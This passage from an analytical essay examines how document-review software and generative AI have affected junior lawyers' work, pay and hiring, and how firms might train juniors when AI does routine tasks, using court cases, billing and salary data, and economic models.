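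MSL's lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 documents and several thousand more that they found through keyword searches and other means. The software then scored the whole collection from 0 to 100. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers would check at least 500 more documents to see whether the software was still finding new relevant material. At the end, they would read another 2,399 from the documents the software had discarded. MSL agreed to show the women's lawyers all the non-privileged documents it had checked, including the irrelevant ones.

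MSL wanted to stop after the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, which it expected to cost $200,000 to review and produce. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody could yet know how many important documents ranked lower. He wanted to see the results before anyone set a cut-off.

The arrangement also moved work to more senior lawyers. Peck noted that the most junior staff usually did manual review, whereas MSL had senior attorneys label the documents that trained the software. The change may not have lasted, as lawyers were saying within a few years that firms had begun to give the labelling to more junior people.

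### What law firms' bills show

If software had replaced large numbers of associates, document review should once have taken up much of their time. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, checked this with invoices law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015, which totaled $2.31bn for 2014 alone. Document review made up 4.1% of the hours billed at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers and 3.6% at smaller firms.

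The table gives the figures for the largest firms by seniority. The last row follows from the other two.

| | Associates, first two years | Other associates | Partners | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the firm's billed hours | 18% | 50% | 32% | 100% |
| Share of own hours spent on document review | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Share of all document review hours | 37% | 54% | 9% | 100% |

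The newest associates spent less than a tenth of their time on document review, though this was about twice the share that other associates spent. More experienced associates did over half of the review that firms billed because there were more of them.

Remus and Levy then estimated how much of lawyers' work the technology of the time could replace. They assumed it would remove 85% of the hours spent on document review. They assumed a 19% reduction for tasks where software could do a substantial part of the work, such as legal research and checking contracts before a merger, based on a study of a bank. For tasks such as appearing in court and advising clients, they assumed 5%, based on a study of electronic medical records. If firms adopted all the technology at once and had no more work than before, they would need 13% fewer hours from their lawyers. Spread over five years, the reduction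 would be about 2.5% a year.

Document review accounts for only about a quarter of that loss, and more than half comes from the middle group of tasks, which all ranks share. Applying the same percentages to each rank gives a loss of about 17% for the newest associates, 14% for other associates and 12% for partners. By this estimate, the software of the 2010s affected every rank, juniors somewhat more than the rest. Remus and Levy admit that the estimate is rough, because it relies on figures borrowed from banking and health care.

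The invoices also leave out contract attorneys, who did most of the reviewing. These are qualified lawyers whom a firm or its client hires by the hour or by the project, outside the firm's career ladder. The invoices also omit lawyers who practise alone, about 40% of the profession. Lawyers have some freedom in how they describe their time, and a partner may relabel it before the client sees the bill. Firms do not bill all of their new associates' hours, so some of the associates' review work may not appear. A 2011 survey found that a fifth of corporate legal departments refused to have first- or second-year lawyers on their cases.

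The 4.1% figure therefore shows how little review was left for associates by the mid-2010s, but not how much there had been earlier. The share at the largest firms was already down to 6% in 2012, when courts had just begun to accept predictive coding, so software can hardly explain that low share. The fall from 6% is weak evidence of software's later effect, because the set of clients in the data changed from year to year.

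### Outsourcing, the 2008 crisis, software and growing data

Law firms began outsourcing document review before they automated it. Remus and Levy's interviews suggest that by 2004 firms could hire large numbers of contract attorneys to classify documents for much less than associates cost, which clients had been pressing for. Some work also went to English-speaking lawyers in countries such as India and the Philippines. Dorf therefore thought the software would mostly take jobs that American associates were losing anyway.

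The financial crisis of 2008 then cut the number of associates directly. In 2009 the 250 largest American firms laid off 5,259 lawyers, including 8.7% of their associates. That was three years before Peck's decision, when few firms were probably using predictive coding. The crisis also gave clients more power to insist on cheaper reviewers and keep the newest associates off their cases.

After that, software reduced the number of documents lawyers had to read, while the growth of data increased it. The table continues the earlier example, assuming that senior lawyers label the sample, contract attorneys read the top-ranked documents, and the number of documents then grows tenfold while the software stays just as accurate.

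| Stage | Senior lawyers' hours | Associates' hours | Contract attorneys' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associates read one million documents | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Contract attorneys read them instead | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Software ranks them first | 100 | 0 | 1,200 |
| The case has ten million documents | 100 | 0 | 12,000 |

Outsourcing alone removes all the associates' hours. Software then removes 94% of the contract attorneys' hours, and growth in data restores more than half of those lost hours. The number of documents would have to grow almost seventeenfold to restore all 20,000 hours, and none of that work would go to associates.

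It is uncertain whether software has reduced demand for contract attorneys more than the growth in data has raised it. Discovery managers told Remus and Levy that predictive coding had replaced contract attorneys on parts of the work, but that the volume of documents had grown enough to keep the number of attorneys up. Three years later, Keeling and colleagues quoted a job site for contract attorneys as saying that the need for large numbers of them had "dwindled", while demand for people with more technical expertise had grown. One such site had more than 14,000 contract attorneys looking for work at one point. Neither account is based on a count of jobs. Bennett Borden, a lawyer who ran a discovery practice, told the ABA Journal that he could do more with ten expert reviewers than with 100 contract attorneys.

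Cheaper document review can also lead to more of it. Each side's effort in a lawsuit depends partly on the other's, so both may use the hours they save to look for new things to argue about. Remus and Levy compare this with cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers in each bank branch. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and for a time the number of teller jobs per person rose.

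### Lola v. Skadden and the status of review

Outsourcing opened a wide pay gap between lawyers doing similar work. David Lola, a licensed lawyer, reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden through a staffing agency. Stempel (2015) reports in *N.Y. Law Firm Skadden May Be Required to Pay Overtime* that Lola earned $25 an hour, while junior associates started at $160,000 a year. Lola worked 45 to 55 hours a week, according to Courthouse News. At 50 hours a week for 50 weeks, he would earn $62,500, about 39% of an associate's starting salary, a gap that doesn't appear in figures for associates' pay.

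Lola received the same $25 an hour for overtime. American law entitles most hourly workers to one and a half times their normal pay for hours beyond 40 a week, which would have added $125 to a 50-hour week. But the rule does not cover people practising law, so Lola had to argue that his work was not legal practice. Skadden, which charged clients for legal services, argued that it was.

A trial judge sided with Skadden, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived the claim in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom* (2015). Lola said he had only sorted documents into categories using criteria that others had written and drawn boxes around material to black out. The judges decided that if this was true, he had "provided services that a machine could have provided". OnLabor's *Engaged in the Practice of Law* explains that under North Carolina law, which applied because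 Lola did the work there, legal practice requires at least a little independent legal judgment.

The decision left open whether document review in general is legal work. At that stage the judges had to assume that Lola's description was accurate, and no court ever tested it. ABA Journal's *Skadden, staffing agency OK payment of $75K to doc-review lawyer trio* reports that the case ended in a $75,000 settlement for Lola and two other reviewers.

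Another judge reached the opposite result that December in *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, LLP* (2015), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. William Henig had reviewed about 13,000 documents for the firm at $35 an hour, according to CloudNine, which sells discovery software. The judge accepted that the work was rote but denied him overtime, ruling that it counted as practising law because he had used some judgment in deciding whether documents were relevant or privileged.

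The reasoning in Lola's case could apply well beyond document review. Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work* quotes a passage in which both sides agreed that someone doing tasks a machine could do entirely is not practising law. By that test, less work counts as legal practice as software improves. A contract attorney might gain overtime pay but lose the status that sets lawyers apart from cheaper competitors. However, the judges did not have to resolve a dispute on this point, because both sides agreed.

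### More lawyers without more demand

One reply to fears about discovery software is that the number of lawyers and paralegals kept growing, which is true for lawyers. Remus and Levy calculate from government data that the number of lawyers grew by 1.9% a year between 2007 and 2013. But spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, fell by 0.6% a year over the same period, so spending per lawyer fell by about 2.5% a year, or roughly 14% over the six years.

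The number of lawyers can grow even when demand for their work is weak, because people who entered law school in good times qualify a few years later whether or not firms need them. Remus and Levy see this imbalance as a more important cause of lawyers' troubles than software. The number of lawyers also would not change if firms replaced an associate earning $160,000 a year with a contract attorney earning $25 an hour, because each counts as one lawyer.

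Total paralegal employment is an equally poor test. Paralegals did some document review, but they also keep files, prepare forms and manage cases, and growth in those tasks could hide a loss of review work. Remus and Levy expected filing and billing software to affect mainly paralegals and clerical staff. To learn whether discovery software cost paralegals their jobs, researchers would need to follow those who worked on large lawsuits and compare them with paralegals in fields with little discovery, such as wills or house sales.

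### Document review in 2026

Fourteen years after Peck's decision, review is still the most expensive part of discovery. Guruli (2026), in *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, reports that attention has shifted to generative AI but that the older software is still used. Guruli, who directs electronic discovery at the law firm WilmerHale, advises new lawyers to consider keyword searches, technology-assisted review and generative AI together and choose the combination that suits the case. This advice comes from one practitioner, whose firm sells such services, and doesn't measure how many firms use each tool.

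Generative AI can work from a written description of what is relevant, so it needs fewer labelled examples. In the earlier case, doing without the 5,000 labels would save only 100 of the 1,300 hours, because reading the top-ranked documents takes the other 1,200. If a better model ranked the same 16,000 relevant documents within its top 20,000, reading those 20,000 would take only 400 hours. If both sides trusted the model enough to hand over its selection unread, checking a sample of 2,400 discards would take about 48 hours.

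The last step is the hardest to take, because a privileged document that slips through can reveal a client's legal advice to its opponent. Keeling and colleagues saw this as a major risk of using predictive coding without human review. A more accurate model would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Lawyers also have to be able to explain their method. Guruli recommends that they agree on how to check the results, write it down and be ready to describe it to a judge, whichever software they use.

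Guruli still includes reviewers in the team that a large case needs, along with discovery lawyers, data specialists and people who design the process. New associates who understand sampling and recall may find work designing that process. Contract attorneys do most of the remaining reading, so they have more to lose than associates if generative AI makes it safe to stop having people read the documents.

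## Pay and hiring at professional firms since generative AI

Electronic discovery took over one of junior lawyers' tasks, and generative AI can do many of them. Law firms' hiring and profits do not clearly show that AI is replacing juniors, however. The largest American firms hired fewer 2025 graduates than the year before, while profits per equity partner rose by 14%. But most of the growth in fees came from higher hourly rates, and the same firms employed more lawyers below the top rank.

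Law is the easiest profession to check because its figures are public. The American Lawyer, a trade magazine, ranks the 200 largest US firms by revenue each year and reports what their partners earn. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), whose members include law schools' careers staff and firms' recruiters, collects data on more than 97% of graduates from accredited law schools.

### Two peaks in new lawyers' pay

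New American lawyers' salaries cluster at two levels, which appear as two peaks on a graph. In 1991 there was only one peak. According to NALP's *Salaries for New Lawyers* (2008), the graph changed shape in 2000, when so many large firms raised starting pay to $125,000 that nearly 14% of all reported salaries were that amount. The table combines these early figures with later ones from NALP's *Salary Distribution Curves* and the 2025 survey.

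| Graduating class | Lower peak | Share of salaries | Large-firm pay | Share of salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $30,000–$40,000 | 40% | $70,000 | 6% |
| 2000 | $30,000–$50,000 | 48% | $125,000 | 14% |
| 2014 | $40,000–$65,000 | about 50% | $160,000 | 17% |
| 2022 | $50,000–$90,000 | 52.5% | $205,000–$215,000 | 22.5% |
| 2025 | $60,000–$100,000 | 50% | $225,000 | 21.5% |

The split therefore predates ChatGPT by 22 years. The upper peak also grew mostly before generative AI, as large firms hired a larger share of each graduating class. Between 2011 and 2013, firms with ten or fewer lawyers hired more than twice as many graduates as firms with over 500, but by 2021 the largest firms were hiring more than the smallest.

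Since then the ratio between the two peaks has fallen slightly. Large firms paid $215,000 in 2022, about 3.1 times the middle of the lower range, and $225,000 in 2025, about 2.8 times. The dollar gap was $145,000 in both years. The comparison is rough because NALP chooses where each range begins and ends, and it has data on only half the salaries at small firms. Some large firms raised starting pay to $235,000 in June 2026, after NALP had collected its data.

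### The class of 2025

*Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) reports that 92.8% of that year's law graduates had jobs ten months after graduating, just below the previous year's record of 93.4%. A record 84.6% had jobs that require admission to the bar. Yet the number of graduates with jobs fell by about 2,700, or 7.7%. The employment rate barely changed because the class was also smaller by about 2,700. If the class had been as large as the previous one but had found no more jobs than it did, only about 86% would have been employed.

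AI is very unlikely to have caused the fall in graduates, because most of the class started law school in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The jobs disappeared from several kinds of employer.

| Employer | Fewer jobs than for the class of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 940 | −4.5% |
| Law firms with more than 500 lawyers | 540 | −7.5% |
| Government | 670 | −14.6% |
| Public interest organisations | 475 | −13.9% |
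| Judicial clerkships | 295 | −8.3% |
| Business | 295 | −11.9% |

The first row includes the second. Gray and Taylor attribute much of the decline to politics. The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and agencies withdrew offers that students had already accepted. The administration also cut funding for many public interest groups. Government and public interest employers together account for over 40% of the lost jobs.

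Gray and Taylor mainly attribute the fall in hiring at law firms to the end of the post-pandemic "talent wars", when firms competed fiercely for graduates. They leave open whether the fall is a correction after those years or the start of a lasting change driven partly by generative AI. Both have precedents, as firms cut entry-level hiring after the 2008 recession and again in 2015, when they were adjusting to new technology and cheaper competitors.

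The largest firms hired fewer graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class of 2024. This was their first cut since 2014, but the number of graduates fell by nearly the same proportion. The share of graduates who went to a firm with more than 500 lawyers fell only from about 18.3% to 18.2%. The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause. Large firms find most of their recruits through summer programmes, which students usually attend a year before they graduate. Firms had therefore chosen many of their 2025 recruits by early 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now.

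Business's share of graduates' jobs is the lowest since 1989, which Gray and Taylor see as a possible sign of structural change. A simpler explanation, also found in their report, is that most graduates would rather work as lawyers, so fewer take other jobs when there are plenty of jobs for lawyers, as there were for this class.

Later classes will be a better test. Summer programmes have shrunk sharply over the past two years, which will probably reduce large firms' intake from the class of 2026. The classes of 2027 and 2028 are larger than this one, so any further fall in hiring would leave more graduates without a job.

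The median starting salary in private practice fell by 3.1%, to $155,000, but NALP's *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026) explains that law firms had not generally cut starting pay. A smaller share of the new jobs were at the largest firms, which pay most, and mergers had moved some firms from one size category to another. Pay at the smallest firms rose by 5%, to a median of $84,000, and the median for all law graduates rose by 5.3%, to $100,000.

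### Profits at the top

Equity partners had a much better year than graduates. LawFuel's *2026 Am Law 100* puts average profit per equity partner at the 100 largest US firms at $3.59m for 2025, up 14%. Only two of the 100 reported a fall. The table compares these firms with the ten most profitable among them and with the next hundred (the Second Hundred). The 2024 figures for the first two groups are calculated from the reported growth rates.

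| Firms | Profit per equity partner, 2024 | Profit per equity partner, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most profitable in 2025 | $7.8m | $9.3m |
| 100 largest | $3.15m | $3.59m |
| Second Hundred | $1.10m | $1.21m |

The pay gap between partners and new associates widened. Large firms' usual starting salary stayed at $225,000, while the average equity partner in the top hundred firms went from earning 14 times that to 16 times, before bonuses. The gap had been widening for some time. ABA Journal's *Law firms saw surge in demand and profits in 2025* reports that profit per lawyer at the top hundred firms has grown nearly 54% since 2019. The usual starting salary at large firms rose 18% over the same period, from $190,000.

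Leading firms also pulled further ahead of ordinary ones. The top ten's lead is partly a result of the ranking, since a firm gets into the top ten by having a good year. But the top hundred's average rose from 2.9 to 3.0 times the Second Hundred's, and the dollar gap grew by about $330,000. Above the Law's *The Am Law 200* (2026) quotes the consultant Kent Zimmermann, who attributes the gap to the smaller firms' lower rates and slower growth in demand. He adds that the gap makes it harder for those firms to keep lawyers, which could widen it further.

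One year is weak evidence of a trend, however. In 2024 profits per equity partner grew faster in the Second Hundred than in the top hundred, as Above the Law reported at the time, and both groups could buy generative AI in both years. A firm can also lead without being large. Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out, And Surprise* (2026) lists Wachtell first, with $12.2m per equity partner and 272 lawyers, and Kirkland & Ellis second, with $11.1m and 4,145 lawyers. Britain has a similar divide. Rose (2026), in *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms*, reports a PwC survey in which the ten largest firms were moving further ahead of the rest of the top hundred.

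### What drove the profits

Law firms' fees are growing mainly because of higher rates. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) tracks "worked rates", the hourly prices that clients agree to pay after negotiation. In the first quarter of 2026, these were 7.0% higher than a year earlier, while the hours that clients bought grew by 2.7%, so rates account for about seven-tenths of the growth in fees. Rates rose 9.8% at the 100 largest firms, about 7% at the next 100 and 5.3% at midsize firms. A year earlier, Thomson Reuters found rises of 9.4%, 7.1% and 5.9% for the same groups.

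The Thomson Reuters Institute's next report, *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026), describes another steep rise in hourly rates as part of a trend that began in 2021, before ChatGPT. AI might still help sustain the trend, since clients may accept higher rates if lawyers get more done in an hour. But the index does not measure how much work lawyers do in an hour, and clients have only begun to ask for a share of the savings from AI.

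Deals explain less of the growth in law firm profits than headlines about large mergers might suggest. In the last quarter of 2025, merger work slowed sharply and bankruptcy work grew, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute. Yet profits rose by 14.1%, the biggest increase since the boom of 2021 and early 2022, and Reuters' *U.S. law firm profits leapt in 2025, but ‘warning signs’ loom* attributes this largely to higher billing rates. In early 2026, merger work grew by 4.4%, faster than other kinds of work, until the war in Iran began to stall deals in March. Litigation and general corporate work still added more hours than merger work did.

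Firms also limit how many people share the profit. At the 100 largest firms in 2025, the number of equity partners grew by about 2%, while the number of non-equity partners, who have the title but no share of the profits, grew by nearly 7%. Total headcount grew by 4%. Profit per equity partner rose by 14%, so total profit grew by about 16%. If the number of equity partners had grown as fast as headcount, the same total profit would have raised profit per equity partner by about 12%.

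So restraint accounts for about two of the 14 percentage points. It contributed slightly more at Proskauer, a New York firm that grew in fund, merger and finance work. Proskauer's net income rose by 9.5% in 2025 while its number of equity partners fell by 2.8%, to 141, so profit per partner rose by 12.6%, to just over $5m. Two points every year for a decade would add 22% to profit per partner.

Law firms were restricting equity partnership long before they had AI. Bloomberg Government's *Simpson Thacher Bucks Industry as Equity Partner Ranks Swell* reports that the top 50 firms increased their equity partners by an average of only 15% between 2011 and 2024, or about 1% a year. Mayer Brown's *Will Big Law Firms Actually Grow Their Equity Ranks in 2026?* (2025), an article reprinted from The American Lawyer, reports that 82% of large-firm leaders plan to add equity partners over the next two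 years. Between 2019 and 2024, 68% of firms said they had added equity partners, yet the total grew by 0.7% a year.

In the second quarter of 2026, clients bought more hours from associates, with a larger increase for non-equity partners, while equity partners' hours fell. The ratio of non-equity to equity partners' hours reached its highest level since late 2018. This is evidence against the idea that AI is letting partners manage without associates, since associates' hours should then be falling. Firms still have their traditional pyramid structure, but non-equity partners in the middle now do a larger share of the work.

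AI has so far been mostly a cost in firms' accounts. Spending on technology and knowledge management, including the staff who run it, was 10.6% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, and pay per lawyer rose by about 5%. The Thomson Reuters Institute calls AI's effect so far "additive rather than substitutive". AI may yet favour the largest firms, whose technology and knowledge management spending per lawyer rose by 8.4%, compared with 6.2% at midsize firms. This is consistent with Meng and Chen's prediction that AI will widen gaps between employers.

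Some of the extra revenue does come from AI-related legal work. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in demand to this work and to higher rates. A firm can profit from advising clients on AI whether or not its own lawyers use it.

### Firms that name AI as a reason

A few firms say AI has reduced their need for beginners. MinterEllison, one of Australia's largest law firms, cut its graduate intake for 2025–26 from 104 to 72. According to Lawyers Weekly, the firm's chief people officer, Rachel Banks, said AI was making "some of the more routine work graduates traditionally start on" more efficient, while demand was shifting to complex matters. beSpacific's *Minters breaks the big law silence*, quoting the Australian Financial Review, says AI was part of the reason for the cut and that client demand remained strong, which, if true, means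 a shortage of work cannot explain it.

LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales, reports that other firms in Australia, including Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Norton Rose Fulbright, Allens and Mallesons, have also reduced their graduate intakes but deny that AI is the cause. In August 2026 Matthew Taylor (2026) reported firms' hiring plans in *How AI is changing the way BigLaw firms are training graduates*. Clayton Utz expected 64 graduates the next year, down from 72, and said it wanted to give each one more experience and closer contact with important work. Corrs Chambers Westgarth expected around 90, much as before, and Macpherson Kelley planned no change.

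These statements are not conclusive evidence of AI's effect on hiring, because firms have reasons to exaggerate or play down its role. A firm that credits AI sounds modern, and may prefer that to admitting it hired too many people in earlier years. But clients who hear that AI now does work they used to pay graduates for may ask for a discount. A firm that denies AI's role avoids such requests and is less likely to deter good applicants. MinterEllison's admission is more credible because it is commercially awkward, but the firm gives no figure for how many of the 32 places AI accounts for.

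Big cuts at a few law firms in Britain have had little effect on the total number of training contracts, the periods of paid training that trainee solicitors complete before they qualify. Legal Cheek found that the number on offer at 109 firms fell from 2,593 to 2,549, or 1.7%. Linklaters alone went from 100 to 60, so the other 108 firms together lost a net four places. Freshfields cut its intake from 85 to 70 and Pinsent Masons from 68 to 54, but several American firms in London expanded, including Gibson Dunn, from 15 to 25, and Milbank, from eight to 15.

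Legal Cheek thinks the cuts are largely explained by the growth of solicitor apprenticeships, which take school leavers through six years of work and study. Linklaters takes about six apprentices a year and will have roughly 40 once the scheme is full. But a training contract normally lasts two years, so 40 fewer places a year means about 80 fewer trainees at any time. Apprentices could replace at most half of them, and in their early years apprentices do work closer to a paralegal's than a trainee's. AI, the weak British economy or both could therefore also have contributed. Firms often recruit trainees two years ahead, so the cuts may reflect the work they expect more than the work they have.

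Axios mentions job cuts at Clifford Chance in an article about the supply of young lawyers, but this much-cited example concerns back-office staff. Milmo (2025) reports in *Top law firm cuts back-office staff as it increases use of AI* that the firm was removing about 50 posts in London in areas such as finance, human resources and IT, with AI as one factor. Clifford Chance still offers 100 training contracts a year, the most of any firm on Legal Cheek's list.

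### Accounting and consulting

Accounting firms have cut graduate hiring more sharply than law firms as a whole, and they too give mixed reasons. *PwC slashes 200 graduate roles amid UK slowdown* reports that PwC's UK head, Marco Amitrano, named weak productivity as the biggest reason for the smaller intake and said clients were "watching and waiting" before investing. He also said AI was reshaping jobs, but that new tools and training were offsetting more serious disruption for now.

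Artificial Lawyer's *Broken Ladder* (2026) says firms such as KPMG cut entry-level roles by up to 29% in their last hiring round, and warns law firms that they face the same economics. But if PwC's account is right, the comparison overstates AI's part, since a slump in clients' spending would produce the same cuts. The payments company Klarna also began rehiring people after going too far in replacing them with AI, according to a Fortune (2025) article on PwC's cuts.

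The clearest sign in consulting is starting pay. Ben's Bites' *consultancies like McKinsey froze graduate pay offers for 2026* relays a Financial Times report that the pay freeze was the third in a row, and that gains from AI had prompted debate over whether firms need so many junior advisers. AI may be weakening graduates' bargaining power, but large American law firms also held their usual starting salary at $225,000 for the classes of 2024 and 2025 while their profits rose sharply. McKinsey and its main rivals are private and do not publish profit per partner, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the money saved on graduates has gone to partners, to clients or into AI.

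## How juniors will be trained if AI does their work

A firm that hires fewer graduates saves money immediately, but in ten years it will have fewer experienced people to choose from. If many firms do the same, the profession could run short of senior staff, and those who remain could charge more.

### A shortage that arrives ten years late

Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 trainees a year, and 300 of them become seniors after ten years and work for another 20. The profession then has 6,000 seniors. Now suppose firms halve their intake for ten years. The number of seniors doesn't change in that decade, because the people reaching senior rank started before the cuts. In the next decade, 150 people a year become seniors while 300 retire, so the total falls to 4,500.

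Losing a quarter of the seniors would raise the pay of the rest only if AI still could not do their work by then. Firms could also avoid the shortage by promoting 60% of trainees instead of 30%. Most juniors now leave under the "up or out" rule, so firms have some room to do this, but partners would have to promote people they currently turn down.

If AI does juniors' early work, the senior professionals they later become might be less capable than today's. Issues' *The AI Expertise Paradox* argues that professionals develop judgment through "productive struggle", which means explaining, making mistakes and correcting them.

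### Paying for training with routine work

In *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), Garicano and Rayo modelled an expert training a novice who has no money. The novice works in exchange for training and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. Garicano and Rayo added AI to the model in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025).

Suppose a junior's routine work is worth $200,000 a year to a firm, and training the junior takes $50,000 of senior people's time. The firm can pay the junior up to $150,000 without losing money. If AI can do the same work for $50,000, the junior's work is worth at most $50,000 to the firm, and the cost of training leaves nothing for wages. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

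| Case | Value of the junior's work | Cost of training | Highest wage that covers the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| AI does the routine work for $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| AI does the routine work for $20,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| AI does the routine work and the junior does harder work | $130,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |

In the third case, the junior would have to pay the firm. The fourth case is more hopeful, but it works only if the junior can do something useful that AI cannot.

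### When apprenticeship survives

AI can also make trained people more productive, which gives firms a reason to keep training them. The later version of *Training in the Age of AI* uses an "expertise leverage ratio" to compare these effects. The ratio is the output of a fully trained professional divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If it is above Euler's number, *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it.

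A simplified version of the model shows why the threshold is *e*. Suppose a junior works without pay until training ends after *T* years, and then earns their full output, *Y*, each year. To stop the junior leaving early, the firm has to teach gradually, so that finishing the training is always worth the wait. If people discount future income at a rate of *r* a year, the junior's work during training is worth

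Y × T × e^(−rT)

to the firm in today's money. Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but the firm must then start the junior with less knowledge. The value is highest when *T* is 1/*r*, and the junior's starting output is then *Y*/*e*.

AI that produces less than *Y*/*e* does not change this arrangement. If AI produces more, the junior has to start at AI's level to be useful, which leaves the firm less to teach. The table uses a discount rate of 20%.

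| Output of a trained professional | Output needed to match AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $150,000 | 3.3 | 5.0 years | $920,000 |
| $500,000 | $300,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 years | $766,000 |
| $500,000 | $400,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $446,000 |
| $900,000 | $300,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 years | $1,655,000 |

The value in the first row is the same as it would be without AI. If recruiting and teaching a junior costs a total of $800,000, the firm would train someone only in the first and last cases. If it costs $600,000, training is also profitable in the second case, so a ratio below *e* does not always end training.

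But a ratio above *e* may not last. If AI's output in the last row rises from $300,000 to $400,000 while the junior is still learning, the ratio falls to 2.25. Firms that expect this may stop hiring juniors before it happens.

Even when apprenticeship survives, pay can become more unequal. The trained professional in the last row earns $400,000 more than the one in the first row, but both are unpaid as trainees. Real trainees earn a salary, but judging from the model, the extra value AI creates goes mainly to firms and people who have finished training.

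### One firm's saving and the profession's loss

Garicano's *The AI Becker problem*, in Silicon Continent, connects this argument to the economist Gary Becker's observation that firms spend too little on teaching transferable skills because rivals can hire the workers they train. Law firms got round the problem by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for first-year associates' contract review, which covered the cost of training them.

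Suppose AI takes over that work and training an associate now costs the firm $100,000 more than the associate brings in. Once trained, the associate will generate $160,000 in profit for whichever firm employs them. A firm that is sure of keeping the associate gains $60,000. If there is a 50% chance that the associate leaves, the firm's expected profit falls to $80,000, so it loses $20,000 on average and is better off not training anyone. The profession then misses a $60,000 gain. The associate could make up the difference by accepting lower pay, but only down to what they need to live on.

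Even flexible wages might not solve the problem. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an industry in which people learn by doing tasks and later become managers. How fast they learn depends on how much work firms collectively leave to juniors. No single firm or worker can change that amount by much, so nobody considers the effect on learning when deciding what to automate.

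If people can learn a lot from their work, the model may have two stable outcomes. In the first, firms leave juniors enough to do, the juniors become skilled managers, and the managers use AI to create new tasks for the next generation. Cheaper AI then speeds up learning. In the second, firms automate so much that few people gain experience, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. Firms' profits are about the same in both outcomes, so workers bear nearly all the loss from the second.

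Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks. They oppose a general tax on AI because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work. Their model does not show which outcome to expect in law or accounting.

Garicano points to Singapore, where the SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Competing firms could also share the cost of a joint training scheme. Kellogg Insight reports another possibility, in which trainees accept lower pay for an extended period after they qualify. That would reduce the risk of poaching, but juniors would bear the cost and the pay gap between them and partners would last longer.

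### Learning from weaker mentors

Training can get worse even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models juniors who acquire the skill of whichever senior they work for. If AI means the best seniors need fewer juniors, the juniors they no longer need move to weaker seniors, learn less and later become weaker mentors themselves.

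In Ide's model, juniors would pay to stay with the best mentors, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against what they will learn, because a lender cannot repossess knowledge. The most they can offer is to work for free, so the best seniors have more applicants than places. Ide notes that McKinsey accepts 0.6% of applicants and Boston Consulting Group 1%, though he acknowledges that firms also reject people to select the most able.

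In Ide's numerical illustration, automation reduces the number of juniors each senior needs from 1.7 to 1.2. Output then grows by about 10% per period instead of 30%. A period is about ten years, judging by the discount rate.

| Periods after the new automation | Output compared with no new automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

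The initial gain comes because machines do the work better and juniors move to seniors who could not afford to hire before. A firm looking ten years ahead would see only benefits. The numbers are not estimates for any real profession, and the size of the loss depends on the strong assumption that juniors copy their mentor's skill exactly.

The result reverses if automation saves the best seniors so much supervision time that they take on more projects and more juniors in total. Ide thinks the fall in junior employment fits displacement better, but the data do not show whom the remaining juniors work for. He cites anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller firms. There is no sign of this yet in American law, where the share of graduates joining the largest firms barely changed between the classes of 2024 and 2025.

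The evidence that mentors matter is better. In research described by Ide, Emanuel and colleagues used office closures and later return-to-office rules to compare software engineers at a large American company. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback, later wrote better code and were more likely to be hired away to better jobs. The last finding illustrates Becker's problem, because another employer got the benefit of the mentoring.

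Some routine work teaches juniors very little. In an extension of Ide's model, automating such tasks raises output without weakening training. Much document review may be work of this kind, if Dorf was right to compare it to a hazing ritual.

### A trial of learning with AI

The trial in which AI revision improved weak legal memos and worsened strong ones also tested whether AI harms learning. Daniel Schwarcz, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen published it in April 2026. About 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota did four consecutive tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law. A consultant who commented on a draft of the study describes the details in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*

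| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the client memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

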